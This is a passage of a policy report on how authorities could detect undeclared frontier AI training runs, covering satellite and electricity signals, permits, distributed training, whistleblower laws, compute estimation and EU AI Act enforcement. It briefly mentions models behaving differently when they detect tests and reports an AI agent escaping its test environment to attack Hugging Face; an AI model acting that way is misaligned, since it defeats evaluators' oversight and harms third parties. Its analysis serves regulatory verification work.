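The Federation's two case studies show how images can expose a false or outdated statement. Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its 100 MW site in Ajman were complete. An image from 3 April showed that builders had not finished the foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

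The other case is xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis. The company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs taken for local campaigners in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. Estimates of the site's power based on its cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, while the local utility expected to supply 300 MW. Analysts estimated the capacity of a third substation more accurately. It looked about the same size as a neighbouring one planned for 150 MW, and the utility later announced that it would provide another 150 MW.

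Both companies had publicised their sites, so the cases provide evidence about checking a known data centre but little about finding one that its owner has tried to hide.

### Electricity records

AI data centres use a large and nearly constant amount of electricity, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. An authority could ask utilities for a list of customers with this pattern. The utilities would have to cooperate, which a national authority could require by law but a foreign one could not.

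A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be among a utility's largest customers. One with 10,000 would draw 10 MW, which is still noticeable, but many other sites use as much. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, as well as smelters, paper mills and chemical plants. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 MW, enough to power tens of thousands of H100s. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses about as much electricity as a large hospital or a refrigerated warehouse, and one with 100 would not stand out among millions of ordinary business customers.

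A developer could generate its own electricity, as xAI did in part. Utilities would then have no record of the full load, but gas turbines are visible from the air and normally need a pollution permit. Koopmanschap and Barten note that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own power could make on-site generation look normal.

A disguised site might also take over a factory's electricity supply. The draft treaty's commentary suggests sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has secretly converted it into a data centre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts the power of Bahrain's smelter at 1.6 GW. A tenth of that would run about 100,000 H100s, so inspectors would also have to check that a working smelter produces as much metal as expected from the electricity it uses. The commentary argues that inspectors would easily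 recognise racks of servers once inside.

Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining images with electricity records, since a building that looks ordinary may still use too much power. Suppose a region has 10,000 large buildings, and images wrongly flag 2% of them while electricity records wrongly flag 1.5%. If the errors were unrelated, about three ordinary buildings would appear on both lists. In practice there would be more, because a refrigerated warehouse needs both constant power and heavy cooling. The list of buildings flagged by both methods would still be much shorter than either list alone.

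Two other methods can help confirm a suspicion. Ground sensors near a site can pick up vibration from fans and compressors. This is particularly useful if the chips are underground, although damping can suppress the vibration. Intelligence agencies can also look for unusual internet traffic, but the heaviest traffic in a training run stays inside the building.

### Construction and supplier records

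A large data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Once running, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. The authority therefore has far more time to notice the construction than the training run, unless the developer moves into an existing building.

Construction also produces paperwork. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application lists their number and power. Some applications also include blueprints and the owner's name. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six sources, including permits, cooling equipment and company statements, and got estimates of between 139 and 190 MW per building.

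Only some local governments publish permits online, and a permit in the name of a property company may not reveal who will use the chips. Even at well-documented sites, Epoch AI often cannot tell which AI developer is renting the capacity. An authority with legal powers could supplement any reports from chip sellers by asking the makers of chillers, generators and transformers where they had delivered their products.

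Public records become less useful as sites get smaller. A 100,000-chip site needs a major grid connection and hundreds of workers, while a 100-chip site may need only a delivery and an electrician. A developer can also describe a larger project as something else in its permits. Partly for reasons like these, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images and public records as supplements to stronger checks, such as monitoring devices attached to chips and programmes for whistleblowers.

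An extreme case shows how construction could reveal a site that is almost undetectable once it is running. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considered a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in 75 to 100 sealed pods on the seabed. It would release up to 200 MW of heat into the sea, and the resulting rise in temperature is roughly

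temperature rise = heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing)

If a cluster is 100 metres wide and its heat mixes through the top 10 metres of water, a current of only 0.17 metres a second would keep the rise in water temperature to 0.3°C. That is within the sea's natural variation, so a satellite would probably not detect it. In a calm lake, the rise could be 0.7°C or more. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers, but probably only within 5 to 20 kilometres, and ships and wind farms make a similar sound.

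Building the cluster would be much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the kind of power cable required, and most broadcast their position. The pods would also need repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour, and many common repairs require somebody to unplug and reconnect a cable. Teague and colleagues conclude that a developer would find it easier to hide chips underground or in an ordinary industrial building. Such a site would be easier to detect once running, but building it would attract less attention.

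### Training spread over many small sites

All these detection methods rely on the chips being in one place, as they are in conventional training. Newer training methods compress the data sent between sites and let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine what they have learned. Ordinary internet connections can then be enough to link the sites, and each site can be too small for a utility to notice or for anyone to spot in satellite images.

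*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest published run of this kind so far. Participants around the world trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, and it performed about as well as models of similar size trained on conventional clusters, although the comparison was not fully controlled. Rahman gives its training compute as 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the European threshold. *Agora* (2026) describes a smaller, more recent run, in which participants trained an 8-billion-parameter model between 14 May and 23 June 2026 using 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP. About 22 H100s in one room could have done the same work in the same time.

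Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest decentralized training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the leading models, but that their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models. Epoch AI expects decentralized runs to remain behind for the rest of the decade, mainly because their organisers will struggle to gather enough chips.

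Filing thresholds do not rise as leading developers use more compute, however. If the 20-fold trend continued from *Covenant-72B*, training over the internet would reach 10^25 FLOP in about a year and 10^26 in less than two. The run that followed was smaller, so the trend may not continue. But Epoch AI also calculates that a network with the peak computing power of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twice the European threshold.

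Some sceptics think distributed training will eventually defeat the whole approach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites one critic, Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would mean controlling distributed computing everywhere. According to the paper, if distributed training methods keep improving, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect leading training runs physically.

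The current projects are poor evidence that anyone could do this in secret, because they recruit participants openly. A covert developer would have to obtain its own chips and run the sites itself, which costs more. Rahman's simulations suggest that a run of 10^25 FLOP over ordinary internet connections would cost about three times as much as one in a single cluster. Hardware for a run of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the compute, would cost more than 100 times as much as for the 10^25 FLOP run. These figures are uncertain, because Rahman extrapolated the main efficiency estimates from experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model to as many as 250 times that number. Further research could also bring the costs down.

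Much of the extra cost comes from computation wasted because separate copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. A developer that could not afford extra chips would have to train for longer, giving the authority more time to find it. Wasted operations also count toward the legal thresholds, so a developer that scattered its run would have to file for a weaker model than the same compute would produce in one cluster.

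More sites also mean more people who know about the project and more chances of a mistake. If each site has a 1% chance of discovery during the training run, independently of the others, the chance that an authority finds at least one is 39% for 50 sites and more than 99% for 500. Rahman argues that any of the workers who buy, install and repair the equipment at each site could report it. Large purchases leave a financial trail, and inspecting one site may lead authorities to the rest. Detection is less likely if the developer is a government, which can pressure its workers and hide its spending.

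Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic would help much, since nearly all of it is encrypted and a small site's share would look ordinary. A chip registry that records locations would be more effective, partly because a training run spread across many sites needs more chips than one at a single site. Rahman also recommends requiring owners to register clusters with a lot of memory, not just fast ones, since sites with little memory cannot hold a large model. Rahman estimates that this would make a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP about 50% more expensive.

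A few medium-sized sites may be harder to deal with than hundreds of tiny ones. Ten sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each would match the total capacity of a 10,000-chip cluster, but each would use only about 1 MW, so an authority that looked only for 10 MW buildings would miss them all. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight wasted about a third of the compute, far less than the loss it expects with thousands of sites. Using fewer sites would also mean fewer workers who might reveal the project.

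### More efficient algorithms

Barnett reports estimates that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose training a model takes 10^26 FLOP today, or 29 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 10,000 could train an equally able model in the same time about two years from now at the lower rate, or less than seven months from now at the higher rate. A cluster of that size is at the limit of what satellites can reliably find, and the size needed would keep falling.

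More efficient training methods would not make it easier to hide a run above a fixed threshold, because 10^26 FLOP would still take the same number of chip-hours. But they would make models below the threshold more capable, and if lawmakers lowered the threshold to cover those models, the authority would have to search for smaller clusters. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in 29 days, and Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellite images as useless for finding clusters of that size.

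Estimates differ on how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls. After two years, it would have fallen by a factor of nine at the lower rate and 3,600 at the higher one. An authority could plan for the lower rate, but at the higher one, searching for buildings would soon be pointless. Eventually, according to Barnett, someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

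Better algorithms help large developers too, so they would not by themselves let a small hidden cluster catch up with the leaders. That reduces the risk of a secret project overtaking everyone else. But a hidden cluster could still develop a dangerous ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, a year or two after the leaders, and the ability would be no less dangerous by then.

A hidden project also needs researchers as well as hardware. Barnett points out that relatively few researchers can do much to advance the leading models, so a government that recruited several of the best for a secret programme might find their absence hard to explain. A project that only copied published methods could manage with less experienced people. If AI systems could do the research, even an ambitious project might not have to recruit anyone whose absence would be noticed.

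## Learning of hidden projects from insiders and from model performance

Even a project without well-known researchers needs people to install the chips, prepare the training data and pay the bills. Some of them know what the chips are for, which inspectors cannot learn from satellite images or electricity meters. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists employees, contractors and local residents as possible informants. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider's staff may also learn of the project, since they negotiate the contract and repair the machines.

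However, someone who knows about a training run may not know that the developer failed to report it. Lawyers usually handle filings, and an engineer may assume that the lawyers have filed. Public registers help engineers check. Once New York publishes its list, an engineer can see whether their company is registered, but the list will not show whether a registered company is hiding one run.

### The chance that somebody reports

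If each of n people independently has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.99^n

This gives 10% for ten people, 63% for 100 and more than 99% for 500. The 1% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure for AI projects. The results also depend considerably on the other assumptions.

| Project | Chance of at least one report |
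|---|---|
| 100 people, 1% each, for a year | 63% |
| The same people, for a two-month training run | 15% |
| 100 people, of whom only ten know enough to recognise a violation | 10% |
| 100 people chosen for loyalty, 0.1% each | 10% |
| 100 people who are either all loyal (0.1% each) or all discontented (1.9% each), with equal probability | 47% |

In the last row, the average chance per person is still 1%, but the chance of a report is lower than 63% because people on the same project tend to stay silent together. They have the same managers and the same fear of dismissal, and may all hold shares that would lose value if the project were discovered. A manager who recruits through friends and asks each candidate about regulation is choosing people who are less likely to report.

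The formula also fails when the work is divided up. A technician may know that a building holds 5,000 chips but believe they serve customers, while a data engineer may know about the model but not how long it will train. Adding more such people hardly raises the chance of a useful report. Wasil and colleagues name secrecy measures and a small organisation as the obvious ways to defeat a whistleblower scheme.

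Thousands of people worked on Iraq's secret nuclear programme, yet inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 war. If each person had independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a report within the first year would have been almost certain. The formula is therefore a poor guide to state projects, where an informant may risk prison or worse. It works better for a company whose staff change jobs often and can call a regulator at little risk.

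AI may reduce the number of people a hidden project needs. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects AI systems to do a growing share of AI research, perhaps eventually all of it. If a project needs ten people instead of 100, the figure in the first row of the table falls from 63% to 10%.

### Whether the law protects the person who reports

An employee who reports a missing filing may lose their job, shares and future work in a small industry. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI relented after press coverage, but the law had offered him little protection.

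Whistleblower laws differ in whom they protect and in what a person may report. What a person may report matters especially for filing rules, because many of these laws protect only reports of a legal violation, and failing to file is a violation only where a law requires filing.

| Law or bill | Developer's employees | Developer's contractors | Cloud provider's staff | Is a missing filing reportable? |
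|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and general labour law | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes for safety reports; California has no register and requires no notice of training |
| New York Labor Law section 740 | Yes | Yes | Doubtful when reporting a customer | Yes, once the registration duty begins in January 2027 |
| EU whistleblower directive, through Article 87 of the AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, including a missing notice under Article 52 |
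| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Yes | Yes | Probably | Only if federal law requires the filing, which it does not at present |

California protects whistleblowers in two ways. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a catastrophic danger, even one that breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the state's general labour law also protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53. An accountant who learns that a large developer has sent none of its quarterly risk summaries could therefore report this to the attorney general. If the developer had sent every summary but told nobody about a new training run, the accountant would have no violation of SB 53 to report.

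An earlier version of SB 53 protected contractors, but an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists their removal among the amendments. The Institute for Law & AI considers this a serious gap because AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous abilities. SB 53 also doesn't protect a cloud technician, because it forbids only frontier developers to retaliate. The general labour law binds other employers, but a technician might have to persuade a court that this law covers a report about a customer.

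*California § 1107.1* (Counsel Stack, 2025) makes retaliation easier to prove. Employees need only show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so a large company has more to fear from a lawsuit by the employee.

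Large developers in California must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation. This works well when a company has overlooked a filing, but if the directors decided to hide the training run, an internal report mainly alerts them that someone is reporting it.

New York's whistleblower protection comes from its general labour law. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found no whistleblower protections in the RAISE Act as it stood in January 2026, before the legislature amended it in March. Until 2022, the labour law protected most private employees only if they reported an actual violation that endangered public health or safety, which a missing registration would rarely have done. The amendment quoted in Pospis Law's *Proposed Amendments to New York's Whistleblower Law Pass Senate and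 Assembly* (2021) extended protection to anyone who reasonably believes that the employer is breaking any law, rule or regulation.

New York employees must normally try to tell a supervisor first, but not if they reasonably believe that the employer already knows about the problem and will not correct it. In SHRM's *New York Significantly Expands Whistleblower Law*, a lawyer says this exception is so large that the requirement "may as well not exist". The exception would clearly apply to employees of a company that had decided not to register. A cloud technician is in a weaker position, because the section concerns an activity, policy or practice "of the employer", and it is the customer who failed to file.

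The EU offers the widest protection. Article 87 applies the whistleblower directive to infringements of the AI Act, and a developer that fails to notify the Commission under Article 52 infringes the Act. The directive covers employees, the self-employed, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. They may also report breaches at other organisations they deal with through their work, so a cloud provider's employee could report a customer. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the directive, unlike SB 53, also protects family members, which matters where both partners work in AI. The protection is weaker for people who work outside the EU. If an American company trains a model in Texas and sells it in Paris, the engineers who know about the training probably depend on US law to keep their jobs.

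The main federal proposal in the United States is Senator Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect current and former employees and contractors of any employer, not only AI developers, even when they report a violation by someone other than their employer. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and double their lost pay, and workers could not waive these rights by contract.

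The bill protects reports of either a violation of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger". No federal law requires developers to file, so an engineer who knew only that a company had not registered in New York would have to argue that the model itself was dangerous, which is much harder to establish than a failure to register.

The FRONTIER Act would create a federal filing duty but has the opposite fault. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill's sponsors left out the whistleblower protections in their earlier draft. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets up a confidential channel for the public to report safety incidents, but not missing filings. It also requires officials to review developers' incident reports but only allows them to review the public's. A person who reported a missing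 federal registration would be protected if Congress passed both bills, but not if it passed only one.

The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Senator Grassley tried to pass an AI whistleblower bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in November. Sayidali and colleagues report that he and Senator Coons also offered nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

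### Paying for information

Protection at best leaves an informant no worse off, but some governments also pay for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a successful case. Scher reports that it has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people revealed in 2016 that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion a day of customers' funds. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the informants received $83 million, or 20%.

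These sums show that people with valuable information come forward under such a scheme, but not how many would have done so without the money. Financial cases also tend to produce large penalties, which a failure to file may not.

If an engineer expects to lose $2 million by reporting an employer, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the report will lead to a penalty, an award would have to be at least $4 million to cover the loss on average. If the award were 20% of the penalty, as in the Merrill Lynch case, the penalty would have to be at least $20 million. An award of 20% would come to $73,000 from a year of New York's daily fines, and $60 million from Europe's maximum fine for a company with $10 billion in turnover.

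Paying informants a percentage of the fine also encourages delay when fines grow by the day, since an informant who waits a year earns more than one who reports in the first week. An authority could avoid both problems by paying a fixed sum for information that reveals an undeclared run, regardless of the size of the fine, and reducing it if the informant waited without good reason.

Rewards can attract false or speculative reports, but an authority can check many of these with little effort by comparing them with the named company's filings and its cloud provider's records. Rewards also make leniency for late filers more effective, because a company that fears its staff will report it has more reason to file first. Neither the AI Whistleblower Protection Act nor the FRONTIER Act offers rewards.

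Money matters less to people who cannot safely leave the country where they work. Scher suggests guaranteeing asylum to these whistleblowers and their families.

### Interviews, hiring and intelligence

An authority can also approach insiders itself. Scher's paper lists 28 ways governments could verify an international ban on certain AI research, a far stricter rule than a duty to file. For covert projects, Scher expects whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering to be the most effective.

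Interviews can help when staff cannot safely use a hotline. Wasil and colleagues warn that an employer determined to hide a project may stop its staff from contacting the authority, and suggest regular conversations in person. If an inspector interviews everyone privately, a manager also cannot tell who revealed the project. Suppose 20 people know about a hidden run, and each has a 5% chance of admitting it when asked directly. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one admits it is 64%. Coaching by the company's lawyers would lower that chance.

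Interviews have a precedent in the treaty banning chemical weapons, which lets inspectors question a plant's staff. Scher suggests that an official from the researcher's own country could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect researchers from foreign inspectors, but it would make it dangerous for them to speak candidly if the project belonged to their own government.

Scher also proposes written statements from several employees in different divisions. Under a filing rule, the heads of engineering, finance and data centre operations could each confirm every quarter that they knew of no undeclared run. A company could then hide a run only by deceiving its own executives or persuading them to lie. US financial law similarly requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts under threat of criminal penalties. Scher considers the idea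 cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

Hiring can reveal a project before any insider reports it. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development, though the number could be anywhere from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted. Financial records could show that a company was recruiting such people or renting chips. If a trading firm hired 30 engineers from leading AI laboratories and bought 20,000 chips, an authority would have good reason to write to it. The hiring alone would prove little, since the firm might want the engineers to adapt existing models.

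Intelligence agencies could intercept communications or recruit informants, as they have done to find secret weapons programmes. Scher thinks AI research would be harder to detect because its only notable physical inputs are chips and data centres. The catalogue also lists lie detectors and sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters for an illegal project. US intelligence agencies require their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that these tests screen people reliably.

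Screening for a rare offence mostly produces false alarms. Suppose an authority monitors 30,000 researchers, 30 of whom work on a hidden training run, and its method flags 90% of those 30 and 2% of everyone else. It would flag 27 people correctly and about 600 wrongly, so more than nine in ten of those flagged would be innocent.

Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse such methods for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. Officials could read the messages of anyone with the right skills and question their friends. Researchers who expect this may avoid the field, or avoid criticising the government monitoring them. These harms are hard to justify for a filing rule, where the offence is a company's failure to report something it may lawfully do. It seems more proportionate to start with records of the company's chips and contracts,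 and to question its staff only when those records leave something unexplained. Scher regards whistleblower channels as minimally invasive and hard to misuse, which is a good reason to build them first.

### Estimating compute from a released model

When a developer releases a model, its performance can also reveal a missing filing. Scaling laws allow researchers to predict performance from training compute, so an outsider can try to run the calculation backwards. A simplified version of the law is

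L = E + k × C^(−a)

where L is the model's average error in predicting text, called its loss, C is the training compute, E is the error that no amount of training removes, and k and a are constants fitted to earlier models. Results that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 imply that a is about 0.15. Ten times as much compute then reduces the removable part of the error, L − E, by about 29%.

Suppose a known model took 10^25 FLOP and has a removable error of 0.20, while a new model made with similar methods and data has 0.15. The estimate for the new model is

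10^25 × (0.20 ÷ 0.15)^(1/0.15) ≈ 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This estimate is well above the European threshold and somewhat below New York's. But because compute has a weak effect on error, a small mistake in measuring the error causes a large mistake in the compute estimate. If the true error were 0.16, the compute would be 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If it were 0.14, the compute would be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above New York's threshold.

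Outsiders often cannot measure the loss of a commercial model and have to use test scores instead. If scores on some test rose by eight points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and models with equal compute differed by up to four points either way, an outsider who estimated 10^26 FLOP from a score would know only that the true figure was probably between about 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26. A developer can also raise the score without more training by letting the model reason for longer before it answers.

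Better algorithms cause a larger error. Even at the lowest published rate of progress, a model made two years after the known one would need only a ninth as much compute for the same ability. That would lower the estimate from 6.8 × 10^25 to 7.6 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold. An outsider can correct for average progress but not for a method that one company has kept secret. Such methods can come from very small experiments. Scher cites a finding that researchers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop about half of the innovations in two well-known models.

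Distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, further weakens the link between performance and compute. Suppose a company releases a small model that took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train but performs like one that took 3 × 10^25. The company may have used the outputs of a competitor's model, in which case it may have had nothing to report, or those of a larger model that it trained itself and never declared. An authority that notices the discrepancy should therefore ask where the training data came from.

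An authority can use even a rough estimate to decide which developers to question. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, although Google and Anthropic were selling competing models. A regulator could reasonably have written to Google and Anthropic based on their models' performance. Scher similarly treats an unexplained gain in ability as a reason to investigate, not as proof, partly because models can increasingly detect tests and may behave differently during them.

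All of this requires access to the model, so it cannot expose one that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper point out that such a model may still affect the outside world, because companies use their internal models to develop the ones they sell. A company whose products suddenly improved might have a powerful undeclared model, or it might have hired better engineers. If a private group uses its model only to trade, the only outward sign might be higher profits, which have many other possible causes.

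## Acting on a suspected failure to file

Higher profits, a roof covered in cooling units and a cloud bill for millions of chip-hours can all be signs of an undeclared training run, but each can also have an innocent explanation. Even an authority with good detection methods will therefore often suspect the wrong company.

Suppose an authority screens 500 large computing sites, five of which are undeclared clusters. The screen flags 80% of the undeclared sites and wrongly flags 5% of the others, or about four undeclared sites and 25 ordinary ones. A flagged site therefore has only a 14% chance of being undeclared. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. False alarms outnumber real finds, despite the low error rate on ordinary sites, because there are 99 ordinary sites for every undeclared one.

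### How a second signal changes the odds

The authority can update its estimate after each signal:

odds after the signal = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The odds that a site is undeclared start at 1 to 99. The screen is 16 times as likely to flag an undeclared site as an ordinary one (80% ÷ 5%), so a flag raises the odds to 16 to 99. If a second, equally accurate signal also flags the site, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, the odds rise to 256 to 99.

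| Signals that agree | Undeclared sites flagged | Ordinary sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is undeclared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1% |
| One | 4 | 25 | 14% |
| Two | 3.2 | 1.2 | 72% |
| Three | 2.6 | 0.06 | 98% |

If the authority requires all three signals to agree, it almost never suspects an ordinary site, but it misses nearly half of the undeclared ones. If it instead followed up every site that set off either of two signals, it would catch 4.8 of the five undeclared sites on average, but it would also follow up about 48 ordinary sites.

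The second signal helps much less if the same kinds of site cause false alarms in both. Suppose half of the 25 ordinary sites are cold stores, and the second signal flags all of them too. The chance that a site flagged twice is undeclared then falls from 72% to about 20%. A chip seller's delivery records would be a better second signal than another measurement of heat or electricity.

The problem is worse for small clusters because there are many more sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide use more than 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 H100-equivalents. If five of 20,000 were undeclared, a single signal would flag about 1,000 ordinary sites, and requiring two signals to agree would reduce that to about 50. Even if three signals had to agree, only about half of the flagged sites would be undeclared.

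### From inquiry to penalty

The cost of a false alarm to an innocent company depends heavily on what the authority does next. If answering a letter costs $20,000, writing to the 25 ordinary sites would cost their owners $500,000 in total. Inspections at $1 million each would cost them $25 million. If the authority publicly accused one owner worth $5 billion and its shares fell by 2%, that company would lose $100 million in market value.

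It therefore makes sense to send a private letter after one signal, and to demand documents after a second signal or an unsatisfactory reply. An inspection can follow if the documents conflict with outside records. The replies are also evidence, since the owner of a cold store can easily show what is in the building. If 20 of the 25 ordinary owners do so and none of the four others can, nine sites remain, four of which are undeclared.

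To impose a penalty, the authority needs evidence about a particular training run. If it acted on a 72% chance, it would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. Even the owner of an undeclared cluster may never have trained a model above the threshold.

Starting with a letter warns a covert developer, which can then delete its logs. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents can reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, so a developer given a month to reply could finish the run first. Before sending the letter, the authority should ask the electricity supplier, the cloud provider and the chip seller to preserve their records. If an engineer has already handed over convincing documents, an unannounced inspection may be a better first step, where the law allows one.

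### The European procedure

In the EU, a warning from outside the Commission can start a case against a developer that has not notified its model. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The panel can send a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, shows that lawmakers wanted these alerts to add to the AI Office's own monitoring.

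The Commission can then demand information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law firm's summary, says that a request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of possible fines. The Commission can ask for the technical documents that all developers of general-purpose models must keep, unless an open-source exemption applies. Because these documents record training compute, the Commission can ask for the figure without first showing that the model is above the threshold, but it still has to know that the company offers a general-purpose model in the EU.

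If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, require changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability. Its power to enter buildings is narrower. Mondaq describes inspections and interviews only for certain AI systems, such as a chatbot made by the same company as the underlying model. Officials might not have a clear right to go in and inspect the cluster where a company trained an undeclared model.

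The Commission can also designate the model as one with systemic risk, even if the developer has not filed. It does not have to prove a compute figure, because the Act's criteria for designation also include the model's abilities and number of users. The developer then has the same safety duties as if it had notified the Commission. Article 52 of the Act lets the developer ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. A developer that thinks the decision was wrong from the start would have to challenge it in the EU's courts.

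The maximum fine for ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer or obstructing an evaluation is the same as for breaking the underlying rule. This could matter a good deal if, for example, cloud records suggest that a company used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but it replies that it used 8 × 10^24. The Commission has to show when the company knew that its model would cross the threshold to punish the missing notice, whereas it can punish the false answer by showing that the figure was wrong and that the company was at least negligent.

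It is less clear how soon a company that ignores a request would be fined. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission would send a second request before the company risked a fine, but Mondaq does not mention a second request.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną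 inteligencją* adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. (Euractiv and Mondaq give a figure of more than 30 for the copyright group alone.)

The safety questions followed a series of incidents that summer. According to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), an agent built on two OpenAI models left its test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Commission asked companies how they protected their models from theft, what access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored released models. The published accounts mention no questions about undeclared training runs.

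In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A month later, officials were still reviewing the replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which stresses that a request does not mean the Commission has found a violation. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about the incidents, including how many there were and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

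The Commission does not appear to have designated any model whose developer failed to file a notification, or to have publicly accused a company of missing the two-week deadline. Every developer may have filed, or the AI Office may have failed to notice those that did not, or may be dealing with them privately.

Some campaigners doubt that the Commission can check what developers declare about their compute. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories want the Commission to build the capacity to verify these declarations, and to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

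The AI Office has also opened channels for tips, but the public one does not cover model developers' duties. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that insiders can report anonymously through a separate tool, and that companies building products on a model can complain about its developer. A journalist or academic who suspected that a developer had not declared a model would have to write to the AI Office informally.

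### The missing training-data summaries

Another duty in the AI Act shows how well-known companies behave when they do not make a required disclosure. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content on the Commission's form. The duty began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

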